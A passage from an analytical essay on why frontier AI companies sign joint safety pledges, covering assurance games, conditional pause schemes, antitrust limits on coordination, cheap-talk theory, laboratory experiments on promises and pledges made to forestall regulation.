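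Nine hours is fast for companies that rarely agree, and the episode resembles an assurance game in which one player announces a move and the rest say they would join. But an endorsement requires no sacrifice, and the companies also faced other pressure. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Self-interest may also explain the agreement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown can appeal to the leader because it preserves the companies' ranking, and to a company that is behind if it expects the leader to lose more time.

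Anthropic also narrowed what it would accept over the year. Its essay had mentioned a temporary pause. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for going more slowly instead. The premise that firms want shared restraint therefore looks sound for some firms and for moderate restraint. There is much less evidence for it at Meta and Nvidia, whose heads did most to produce the 2026 accord.

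The premise that firms hold back for lack of assurance is harder to test, because a firm that doesn't want to slow down behaves the same way as one that would slow down only if its rivals did. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. Felstead says this was because no developer could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei says the idea made little sense to him in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. If developers generally shared this view, they would not have paused even with assurance that the others would.

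Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause is better evidence. Since 2023 the company had promised in its safety framework to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The new version removed that promise and separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic had promised to accept the payoff of 1 that the table gives a lone careful firm, and it withdrew the promise when it became likely that it would have to keep it. The withdrawal alone is also consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, but a few months later Anthropic said that it would pause if others verifiably did, which makes sense only if it saw itself in an assurance game.

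The February decision is strong evidence against the premise that joint pledges supply the missing assurance. Anthropic made it twenty-one months after its main rivals signed the Seoul promise to halt. If Anthropic had believed them, its own promise to stop would not have been unilateral. It evidently didn't expect their signatures to restrain them. It had good reason for doubt because each company had set its own thresholds, but that means the Seoul text gave its signatories very little assurance about the most important decision, whether to halt.

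The accord of September 2026 also suggests that the companies were not waiting for a chance to slow down together. The heads of the leading developers had endorsed a slower pace seventeen days earlier, and they now had a common text and were meeting with their rivals and a president. Yet none of the accord's four layers limits how fast anyone may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

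Rivals do coordinate on a smaller scale outside the big signing ceremonies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practices, on 26 July 2023, five days after signing the White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. This fits the strict definition fairly well, since a company that tells a competitor about a flaw in its own model takes a risk, and does so partly because it expects to learn of the competitor's flaws in return. The stakes are modest, though, because a warning about a new attack is useful to everyone who receives it and sending one doesn't delay a product. The agreement does not show that members could also agree to delay products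 in return for their rivals doing the same.

Safety practices can also spread between rivals without any of them relying on the others' restraint. Amodei writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that competitors had adopted safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one. Amodei has an obvious interest in telling the story this way, but the mechanism is plausible. Like coordination, it leads several firms to take similar precautions at about the same time, but the first firm acts without any promise from the rest. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators fits this pattern.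 The company made it alone on 12 September, and the accord called for similar outside checks at six companies before the end of the month.

The evidence is therefore much better for a demand for assurance than for the idea that joint pledges have met it.

### What a conditional promise would contain

A company that wanted to coordinate with its rivals could put its condition in writing. It might promise to delay the release of any model above a stated risk level by ninety days. The promise would take effect once at least four of five named rivals had made the same promise and an auditor had confirmed that they were keeping it, and it would end if the number fell below four. The rivals would then know exactly what they could gain by joining and what they would lose by cheating.

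Existing company policies contain something like the second half of this clause. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had written a similar exception into its framework the year before. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that its precautions would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones. These passages are evidence that companies see restraint as dependent on rivals, but they are escape clauses that let a company do less when a rival does less, without obliging it to match a rival that does more.

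An escape clause can still help cooperation begin, because a firm that can withdraw quickly risks less by going first. If the clause raises the lone careful firm's payoff from 1 to 1.5, the trust it needs drops from one half to one third. The danger is that if each company judges for itself whether a rival has cheated, one misread release could give all the others an excuse to relax. Askell and colleagues warned that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement to develop AI responsibly, and that distrust leads to more distrust.

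*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out a fuller scheme, which Felstead summarises. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. The developers then study the capability and reduce the risk, and they resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Because one company's failed test also stops its competitors, they can't profit from its honesty in reporting the failure. Anthropic's requirements for a credible pause are similar. It wants several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with a way for each to verify that the others have stopped. It also wants agreement on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

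The Seoul promise to halt, by contrast, depends only on a company's own models, regardless of what its rivals do. That makes it stronger on paper but harder to keep, as Anthropic found with its own pledge to halt.

### Why competition law stands in the way

Rivals who agree to delay product releases are doing what competition law exists to prevent. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and selling something.

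The danger depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead applies the law to the versions that Alaga and Schuett proposed:

- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one firm's failed test still holds back another firm's product.
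- If the developers sign a pausing agreement with each other, a court may condemn it *per se*.

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove to a court that an agreement existed. Rivals' promises therefore reassure a firm only to the extent that they resemble an illegal agreement.

Safety may not be a defence, either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that the ban on competitive bidding in its ethical code was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A judge might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, since most of the people at risk are not customers of any developer. Few company lawyers would want to test this in court, because private plaintiffs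 can claim three times their losses and the case could last for years. A Lawfare article on how the fear of antitrust action discourages joint safety work includes Anthropic among those asking for more clarity.

European law is broadly similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines fourteen forms of cooperation between AI developers, some possible at the time and others suited to more advanced AI, and concludes that several could infringe Article 101. The article allows an exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, if the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. A narrow safety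 standard might qualify, but a general slowdown would have more difficulty because its purpose is to delay technical progress.

By 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei's call, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The alleged victims included paying subscribers. Public statements of support on the same day are weak evidence of a conspiracy, and the claim may well fail. But companies will be careful about signing anything more specific if a few friendly replies to an essay can lead to a lawsuit.

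Some AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already responded on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said this was his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. There is no sign that any competition authority has since granted a waiver.

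Most specialists seem to agree with him about an exemption but not about leaving the law unclear. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, the most common view among a panel of antitrust experts was that existing law is adequate if the authorities provide some guidance. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One pointed to the long history of industries restricting competition in the name of safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing legal routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. In 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead reports that several respondents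 asked them to protect safety work by AI developers.

A government convener reduces the legal risk modestly. The companies meet in public, with officials present, so the result looks less like a cartel. Each can say it made its promise to the government, which makes an agreement among the companies harder to prove. An administration is also unlikely to prosecute companies over a text the president has just praised. In Brussels, the European Commission both convenes the companies and enforces Article 101.

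None of this gives companies immunity from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and ruled that approval from government officials would not have protected them without authority from Congress. European courts are almost as strict, and excuse companies only if the law required their conduct or left them no room to compete. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue over an agreement even if the White House supports it. A statute that ordered developers to stop at a certain point would largely solve the problem, because they would be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves to stop.

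Legal caution may explain some of the wording that looks like a lack of commitment. A competition lawyer would advise rivals to let each company set its own risk thresholds, as the companies did in Seoul, and to leave the speed of development out of a joint text. So the lack of a promise to slow down is only moderate evidence against coordination.

Antitrust law is a weaker justification for leaving a minimum number of signers out of the 2026 accord. A promise to hire an auditor if rivals do the same doesn't restrict anyone's output, and courts would probably judge it under the rule of reason. Any company that feared being the only one to pay for safety measures would have wanted that condition. The drafters may not have had time to add it in a week, or the accord may have required so little that no company had this fear.

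The deadlines that the six signatories accepted afterwards are closer to real coordination, because each company now knows when its rivals should have an auditor. If one company misses the 31 December 2026 deadline and the others then delay their own plans, they were probably relying on each other. If the others keep to their plans, they had their own reasons for hiring auditors.

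## Signing as cheap talk

Coordination works only if rivals believe one another's signatures, but signing requires almost nothing of a company. According to the cheap-talk explanation, a company signs because refusing would look bad, and then builds its models just as it would have without the pledge.

Economists define cheap talk more narrowly than everyday speech does. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may change what the listener believes. The definition doesn't depend on honesty, and plenty of cheap talk is true. An executive who tells a reporter that her company cares about safety is engaging in cheap talk even if she means it. Inventing test results for a share prospectus is lying, but it isn't cheap talk, because investors can sue.

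### When a costless message informs

Listeners can learn from cheap talk if the speaker has no reason to mislead them. Farrell and Rabin give the example of an employer who wants to put Sally in a hard job if she is very able and in an easy one if she isn't. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the hard one, the employer can simply ask her. But if the hard job pays better and nobody can monitor her work, she will say she is able whether or not she is, so the employer learns nothing from her answer.

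AI companies sometimes have little reason to mislead each other, just as a job applicant who would hate the wrong job has little reason to mislead an employer. If they only needed to agree on a technical format for labelling AI-generated images, and each wanted to use whatever the others used, an announcement would be enough. Announcements about safety are harder to trust, because almost every developer wants the public to think it is careful, whether or not it is.

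*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a listener can partly trust a speaker who has some incentive to exaggerate. The speaker can still convey a rough range, though not an exact value.

A simple version shows why. Suppose a developer's true level of care is a number *t*, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that it wants customers to believe *t* + *b*. It would like to look somewhat safer than it is, but not so safe that a hospital lets its model set drug doses unsupervised and then sues. It can say either "we are careful" or nothing, and customers assume the average level of care among firms that do the same. A firm is indifferent between speaking and keeping quiet at

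*t* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the dividing line is 0.3. Customers estimate the level of a firm that claims to be careful at 0.65, halfway between 0.3 and 1, and that of a silent firm at 0.15. A firm whose true level is 0.2 would like customers to believe it is 0.3. It stays silent because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. If *b* reaches 0.25, the dividing line falls to zero, so every firm claims to be careful and customers learn nothing from the claim.

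Cheap talk theory gives a fairly innocent reason for vague pledges. A precise claim is easy to exaggerate slightly, so listeners discount it, but they may still believe a vague one. A joint pledge, though, is about as vague as a message can be. A company either signs or doesn't, so its signature doesn't show whether it far exceeds the commitments or barely meets them.

### Aumann's objection and Farrell's reply

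A promise about future conduct raises a further problem because it may change what the speaker wants to do. In the assurance game described earlier, a firm whose rival takes care gets 4 by taking care too and 3 by skipping it. If the firm thinks its rival believes its promise and will take care as a result, it wants to keep the promise. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing.

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this is not enough. A firm that has already decided to skip gets 3 if its rival takes care and 2 if the rival also skips, so it will promise to take care in order to persuade the rival to do so. A firm that intends to take care also wants its rival to believe it, since it gets 4 if the rival does too and 1 if the rival skips. Both kinds of firm make the same promise, so the rival cannot tell from it which kind it faces.

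Joseph Farrell, who knew Aumann's argument before it appeared in print, answered in 1988 that the objection is compelling if a firm decides what to do before choosing its words. But a firm that speaks first can then decide what to do based on how its rival is likely to react to what it said. If it expects the rival to believe it, it does best by keeping the promise, and the rival, knowing this, has some reason to believe it. Both positions are logically consistent, so choosing between them requires evidence about how people behave.

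*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports an experiment with 252 participants at a university in Barcelona. Pairs of players chose between a cooperative option and a safe one. Each got 90 points if both cooperated and 70 if both played safe. If only one cooperated, the player who chose the safe option got 80 and the cooperator got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. In most sessions, one player in each pair first sent the other a slip of paper marked with the option they intended to choose. The pairs changed over ten rounds, and nobody knew who their partner was.

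| Version | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|
| No message | 16% |
| Sender chose an option, then wrote the message | 38% |
| Sender wrote the message, then chose an option | 86% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message first | 2% |

Aumann's objection was evidently too strong as a prediction, and whether senders chose before or after announcing mattered in much the way Farrell had suspected. When they chose first, results also varied widely among the six groups, with two cooperating almost all the time and two hardly ever. In the prisoner's dilemma, where cheating is the better choice even against a cooperative partner, 79 percent of senders announced that they would cooperate, but only about one in ten of those did.

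A joint signing differs from this design because all the companies announce at once. Charness also reports a 1997 experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players sent messages. After both had announced that they would cooperate, players did so only 50 percent of the time. In a comparison game, where a player who chose the safe option gained nothing from the other's cooperation, the figure was 96 percent. The messages were the same in both games, but only in the first did an insincere player profit from being believed. A developer that skips two months of testing while its rivals do theirs also profits, so the 50 percent figure seems more relevant. Charness wasn't sure why his own participants were so much more cooperative, but he suggested that two messages at once may be harder to interpret than one.

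The AI companies probably fit both of Farrell's cases, depending on the promise. When six of them signed the 2026 accord, they had models in training and plans to release them, so they must have already made some decisions about those models. They mostly had yet to choose outside auditors. By Farrell's reasoning, the accord is more believable on auditors than on anything that would change a launch date they had already set.

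### What one signature reveals when everybody signs

Game theorists call it pooling when sincere and insincere parties send the same signal, so observers cannot use it to tell them apart. Suppose half of all firms are sincere, meaning they will keep the commitments. If every firm signs, the chance that any given signer is sincere is still 50 percent.

Now suppose that all the sincere firms sign but only 60 percent of the insincere ones do, because the text would cost the others something. Out of 100 firms, 50 sincere and 30 insincere ones have signed, and the chance that a signer is sincere rises to 50/80, or 62.5 percent. In general, if a share *q* of firms is sincere and a share *r* of the insincere firms signs, the chance is

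*q* / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*].

| Insincere firms that sign | Chance that a signer is sincere |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 60% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 0% | 100% |

To coordinate in the six-firm assurance game, a firm that needs four of its five rivals to take care must be about 69 percent sure that each one will, and a firm that needs all five must be 87 percent sure. If a firm initially thinks each rival is as likely to be sincere as not, signatures raise its trust enough only if more than half of the insincere firms decline to sign in the first case, and about 85 percent in the second. If all the insincere firms sign, the signatures give it no more reason to trust its rivals.

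The more complete and uniform the signing, the less readers can learn about a firm from its signature. A full list of famous names looks like success for the convener, who can get one by offering a text that the most reluctant company will accept or by making absence very embarrassing. Either method brings in the firms whose absence would have made the other signatures informative, so a convener who wants an informative list should welcome refusals.

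Signing can even be weak evidence that a firm is insincere. Suppose that 50 of 100 firms are sincere, and that all the insincere firms sign because they plan to do nothing, while a fifth of the sincere firms refuse because their lawyers take each sentence seriously. The chance that a signer is sincere is then 40/90, or 44 percent, down from 50 percent. There is no evidence that this has happened with an AI pledge, but the possibility is a reason not to treat every refusal as an admission of insincerity.

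Pooling also doesn't mean that the signers are insincere. When every company signs, as all six did with the 2026 accord, they could all be sincere or all be insincere, so an observer has to rely on what else is known about each one.

### Promises in the laboratory

In theory, talk should achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, and the Barcelona slips of paper achieved almost nothing. Face-to-face talk has worked much better. In the best-known experiments, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) compared promises alone, penalties alone and the two together. Their paper, *Covenants with and without a Sword*, takes its title from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword are but words.

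In these experiments, each participant received tokens every round and divided them between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared pool. Like a fishing ground, the pool gave good returns if the group used it lightly and poor returns if everyone invested heavily. Each participant gained by putting in more than was good for the group. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports results from such experiments as a percentage of the most the group could have earned.

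| Condition | Share of maximum earnings |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens each, no talk | 37% |
| 10 tokens each, discussion before every round | close to 100% |
| 25 tokens each, no talk | −3% |
| 25 tokens each, discussion before every round | 62% |
| 25 tokens each, fines but no talk | 39%, and no real gain after the cost of the fines |
| 25 tokens each, one discussion and then fines | 85%, or 69% after the cost of the fines |

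Nobody enforced what people agreed in these discussions, and each person still chose in private. Even so, with 10 tokens they broke the agreement in only 19 of 368 decisions (5 percent). With 25 tokens, the temptation was greater and the share rose to 13 percent. Participants learned only the group's total after each round, so they could tell that somebody had cheated but not who. They scolded the unknown culprit at the next meeting, and this often stopped the cheating.

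Ostrom also describes six groups of experienced participants who could write their own agreement, with fines if they wanted them. The four groups that did so earned 93 percent of the maximum and defected 4 percent of the time. The two that made no such agreement earned 56 percent and defected 42 percent of the time. Because the groups chose whether to have rules, part of the gap may reflect more cooperative people choosing to have them.

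These results are evidence against dismissing joint pledges just because nobody enforces them. But in the cases where talk worked, it was repeated, and participants learned quickly and accurately whether the group had kept its word. A signing ceremony doesn't provide repeated talks or this feedback unless the companies or the convener add them afterwards.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested something closer to a formal pledge. Under the Paris climate agreement, countries choose their own targets and then review one another's progress, and the researchers wanted to know whether this would work. They had 195 students at the University of Magdeburg play in groups of five. Each player had five chips worth €0.10 and fifteen worth €1, and every chip given to the common cause returned €0.05 to each member of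 the group. If the group gave 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every player lost €20. Above 50, the risk of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100.

The cheap chips alone could not avert the loss, because there were only 25 of them. Each group set a target, each player pledged a number of chips, and then everyone gave as many as they liked in two stages. In some groups the players also graded each other on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either before anyone gave, halfway through or at the end.

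On average, players pledged less than the target and gave less than they had pledged, with or without grades. Grading raised targets and pledges somewhat, but its effect on what players gave was small and uncertain. The largest increase, 19 percent, came in the groups that graded at the end, and even that was not quite statistically significant by the usual standards. If that increase was real, it still matters, because it cut the average risk of losing the €20 from 84 to 62 percent.

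Individual players who pledged little gave little, with one exception, but those who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes gave very few chips. A low pledge was therefore a much better guide to what a player would give than a high one. When AI companies all sign the same text, a company can make a low pledge only by refusing to sign, so observers lose the most reliable part of the signal. The Seoul commitments restored some of it by having each company publish its own framework, in which an unusually weak promise can stand out.

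Results from students playing for a few euros could understate or overstate how much talk helps companies such as Google and OpenAI coordinate. Anonymous partners who will never meet again can cheat without consequences, whereas the leading AI developers are few, know each other well and will be signing commitments together for years. Charness expected reputation to make coordination easier outside the laboratory. Companies also have their lawyers and boards review promises before making them.

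However, the experimenters told participants after every round exactly how much the group had invested or given, and nobody gives AI companies such a figure for their rivals' safety testing. AI companies are also competing for a vastly larger prize, and in Ostrom's results a larger temptation meant more broken promises. Embarrassment in front of people in the same room helped keep her participants honest. In a company, only the executives can feel that embarrassment, and they may have left by the time a promise falls due. Frank discussion worked so well in the laboratory, but competition law discourages it between company heads, at least about how fast to develop and release their models. On balance, the experiments make it plausible that repeated contact between a few firms can give unenforced promises some force, but they offer little reason to think a single signing that nobody follows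 up would do the same.

### Which clauses cost something

Whether a pledge is cheap talk depends partly on its wording. A clause is cheap talk for a company if it requires nothing new, if nobody could show that the company had broken it, or if it contains an easy way out. Some clauses in a pledge can be cheap talk while others are not.

| Clause | Asks for something new? | Could outsiders show a breach? | Way out |
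|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team models (2023 White House commitments) | Little, for the leaders | Rarely, since there is no minimum | Covers only models stronger than those then on the market |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul commitments) | Yes, for firms that had none | Yes, on the day of the deadline | The company sets its own thresholds |
| Halt if risk stays intolerable (Seoul commitments) | Yes, for nearly all | Hardly, since the company sets the threshold and judges the risk | The company may change its approach if it explains why |
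| Document models (EU code) | Partly | The Commission can ask for the documents; the public can't | A company can leave the code but not the AI Act |
| Prevent unintended hacking (2026 White House accord) | Little on paper, much in practice | Only if an incident becomes known | The company decides what it intended |
| Hire an external auditor (2026 White House accord) | Yes, for some | Yes, but only that an auditor exists | No common standard for the audit |

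The same clause can require no change from one signatory and a lot of work from another. OpenAI had already brought in outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, so the promise to red-team changed little there that July. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one four days before the Seoul summit. A promise to publish a framework required nothing new from these three companies, while a company such as Naver had to write one from scratch. The accord's board committee was also not very new for OpenAI, whose board set up a safety committee in 2024. Duball reported that Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen among developers, which suggests that he was not asking for a sharp change.

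The promises that would cost the most are generally the hardest for outsiders to check. Halting work on a frontier model could cost a company billions, and an outsider would need the company's private test results to show that it should have halted. Publishing a document or naming an auditor costs little and is easy to check. A company that wanted credit for signing without changing its plans could keep the promises that are easy to check and interpret the expensive ones loosely. This doesn't prove that any company intends to do so, because a careful company would also find it easier to make promises it can show it has kept.

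The EU code comes closest to both placing a burden on signatories and checking their compliance, and Meta's public refusal to sign it is consistent with this. The White House's testing scheme of August 2026 is at the other end. Because it is unpublished, an outsider couldn't identify a breach even with full access to a company's records.

A clause can also become harder to satisfy after the signing. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. If the signatories agree on what an audit must cover, a bad audit will be much easier to recognise. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start", which may mean he expects the terms to become stricter or may just be a conventional remark about a modest text.

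### What it costs to break a public promise

One objection is that a famous company always risks harm when it breaks a promise. Its staff may resign, its customers may leave, and investors or courts may hold it to its word. If so, signing is not cheap talk in the strict sense, and the pooling argument is somewhat weaker because insincere firms have a reason not to sign.

The objection is correct, but its force depends on how large these costs are. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied a model in which some false statements carry a cost, and found that the results approach those of pure cheap talk as this cost becomes small. A slight risk of embarrassment therefore does not make a signature a guarantee that the firm will keep its commitment.

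In the assurance game, a firm that plans to skip gains 1 if its promise persuades its rival to take care. Suppose it would lose 3 if anyone discovered that it had broken the promise. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, the expected loss is 0.6, so the firm signs and skips. With an even chance, the expected loss is 1.5, which exceeds the gain, so the firm does better by not signing or by keeping its word. The penalty is the same in both cases, so better checking alone can make a signature informative.

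An expected loss of 1.5 from breaking the promise would change conduct in the prisoner's dilemma too, because keeping the promise would then be better whatever the rival does. If the rival takes care, a signer would get 4 by taking care and 3.5, instead of 5, by skipping it. If the rival skips care, the signer would get 1 by taking care and 0.5 by skipping it.

Of the people who could impose such penalties, staff know the most, because they see the test results. They also have leverage, because rivals are eager to hire them, but they don't always prevail. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, and that the company had ignored those concerns. The Times had seen company emails, so the episode also shows that such warnings can become public, though in this case only after the attack.

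Customers mostly care whether a product works for them, and few can judge whether its developer tested it for catastrophic risks. Investors dislike scandals, but they may value an early release more than avoiding one. They also worry about lawsuits, and Anthropic's prospectus warned them of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, but that suit alleges unlawful access to computers, a claim OpenAI could have faced even if it had never signed a pledge. A court can more easily act on a broken promise if the promise was specific, and most of the demanding clauses are vague.

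Signing together also affects how much a company risks by breaking its word. If six companies make the same promise to appoint an auditor, a journalist can easily check which of them has none, so a company that breaks the promise alone has more to fear than if it had made a promise of its own. If four of the six have no auditor, the story is about the industry, and each of the four can point to the other three.

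## Signing to forestall or shape regulation

A pledge that barely restrains a company can still be worth signing if it persuades lawmakers to wait. Economists have studied this kind of bargain since the 1990s, mostly in polluting industries, where companies promised to cut emissions while a government considered a tax or a statute. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. The companies expect a rule that would cost them something.
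2. A voluntary pledge makes the rule less likely, later or milder.
3. Each company saves more in this way than the pledge costs it.
4. One company's pledge would hardly affect what lawmakers do, but a pledge by all the leading companies might.

The premise about joint action matters most for explaining identical pledges. Without it, each company could strike its own bargain whenever it liked.

### What a pledge can buy

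*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a polluter bargaining over a reduction in pollution. If they agree, no law is passed, but if they fail to agree, the legislature may pass one. Segerson and Wu (2006) note that the polluter in this model can be a single firm or a representative of the whole industry.

If a law would cost a firm 100 and has a 40 percent chance of passing, the firm expects to lose 40 by refusing to bargain, so it will accept any voluntary measure that costs less. The regulator faces the same odds and will accept a measure that does at least 40 percent as much good as the law. Firms that can choose their own methods usually cut pollution more cheaply than firms that follow a statute, so some measure will suit both sides. If the chance of a law doubles to 80 percent, the firm will pay up to 80 and the regulator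 will require twice as much benefit.

Segerson and Miceli concluded that voluntary agreements generally lead to more abatement when a law is more likely. If the threat of a law is strong enough, an agreement can even achieve the level of abatement that is best for society, though this isn't guaranteed.

Companies can also lobby to make a law less likely. In the model of *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, the chance of a law depends on a lobbying contest between environmentalists and polluters. The two sides still reach an agreement that leaves society better off and is more efficient than the quota the legislature threatened. But lobbying and pledging are partly substitutes for the firm. In the example above, each percentage point by which its lobbyists reduce the chance of a law lowers the most it would offer by 1.

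In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) treat the public, rather than a regulator, as the party that decides whether to pursue a law. People who want a law have to organise, which takes time and money, and firms can make this not worth doing. Suppose a campaign would cost the public 10 and the resulting law would be worth 30 to it. The public would gain 20 by campaigning. If the firms first adopt voluntary measures worth 21, a law would add only 9, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so the public doesn't campaign. It ends up with 21 instead of 20, and the firms avoid the stricter law.

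The paper also has evidence from American companies' releases of toxic chemicals. The economists took higher membership in conservation groups as a sign that regulation was more likely, and found that firms cut their releases where membership was higher. Membership is an imperfect measure, since members could also have put pressure on the firms as customers or neighbours.

This result depends on people knowing how much the voluntary measures are worth. American factories have to report their toxic releases every year, but there is no similar figure for how much a red-teaming exercise reduces the risk from a model. If people believe a pledge is worth 21 when it is worth 2, they give up a campaign that would have gained them 18. AI companies could therefore forestall a law by doing much less than chemical companies would have to, at least until an accident shows people how little the pledges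 gave them.

### Why six signatures are worth more than one

Suppose a rule would cost each of six firms 100 and has a 40 percent chance of passing. Each firm that signs a voluntary pledge pays 5 and lowers that chance by 2.5 percentage points. The table shows how each firm fares compared with having no pledge.

| Signatures | Chance of the rule | Expected saving for every firm | Net result for a signer | Net result for a firm that stays out |
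|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 32.5% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 27.5% | 12.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 25% | 15 | 10 | – |

A firm that signs alone pays 5 to save an expected 2.5, but if all six sign, each pays 5 to save an expected 15. More generally, let *R* be the cost of the rule to each firm, *d* the amount by which one signature lowers the rule's probability, *c* the cost of signing and *n* the number of firms. Signing alone is worthwhile if *dR* ≥ *c*, and signing together is worthwhile if *ndR* ≥ *c*. With the numbers above, if each signature lowers the probability of the rule by between 0.83 and 5 percentage points, signing is worthwhile only when all six firms sign.

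The pledge saves firms just as much if it makes the rule milder. If the chance of regulation stays at 40 percent but lawmakers respond to six signatures by passing a version that costs each firm 62.5 instead of 100, each firm's expected saving is again 15.

As the last two columns show, once five firms have signed, the sixth gets 12.5 by staying out but only 10 by joining. Each of the others could make the same calculation, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and agreeing on a date doesn't solve it. The offer has to be all or nothing, so that a single refusal cancels the pledge. Each firm then signs because it gets 10 by signing and zero by refusing.

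A signing ceremony is a convenient way to offer voluntary commitments in the hope of preventing or shaping a law, because the convener can cancel it if an important participant refuses. When firms sign one at a time over a year, each is tempted to wait and let the others commit. Companies that dislike the same law therefore have a reason to sign on the same day, even if they don't trust one another or care how carefully their rivals test their models.

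The last signature may also be worth more than the others. Suppose each of the first five lowers the chance of the rule by only 1.5 points, and the sixth lowers it by 7.5 because a senator can then say the whole industry has dealt with the problem. The total reduction is still 15 points, but signing now saves the sixth firm 7.5 and costs it 5, so it signs without any threat from the convener.

*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) models what happens without an all-or-nothing rule. The regulator sets a limit on an industry's total emissions and promises not to tax the industry if its firms meet the limit voluntarily. In the simplest case, two firms each emit 10 units and earn 100, and the limit on their combined emissions is 16.

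| | Other firm volunteers | Other firm doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm volunteers** | 96 | 84 |
| **Firm doesn't** | 100 | 64 |

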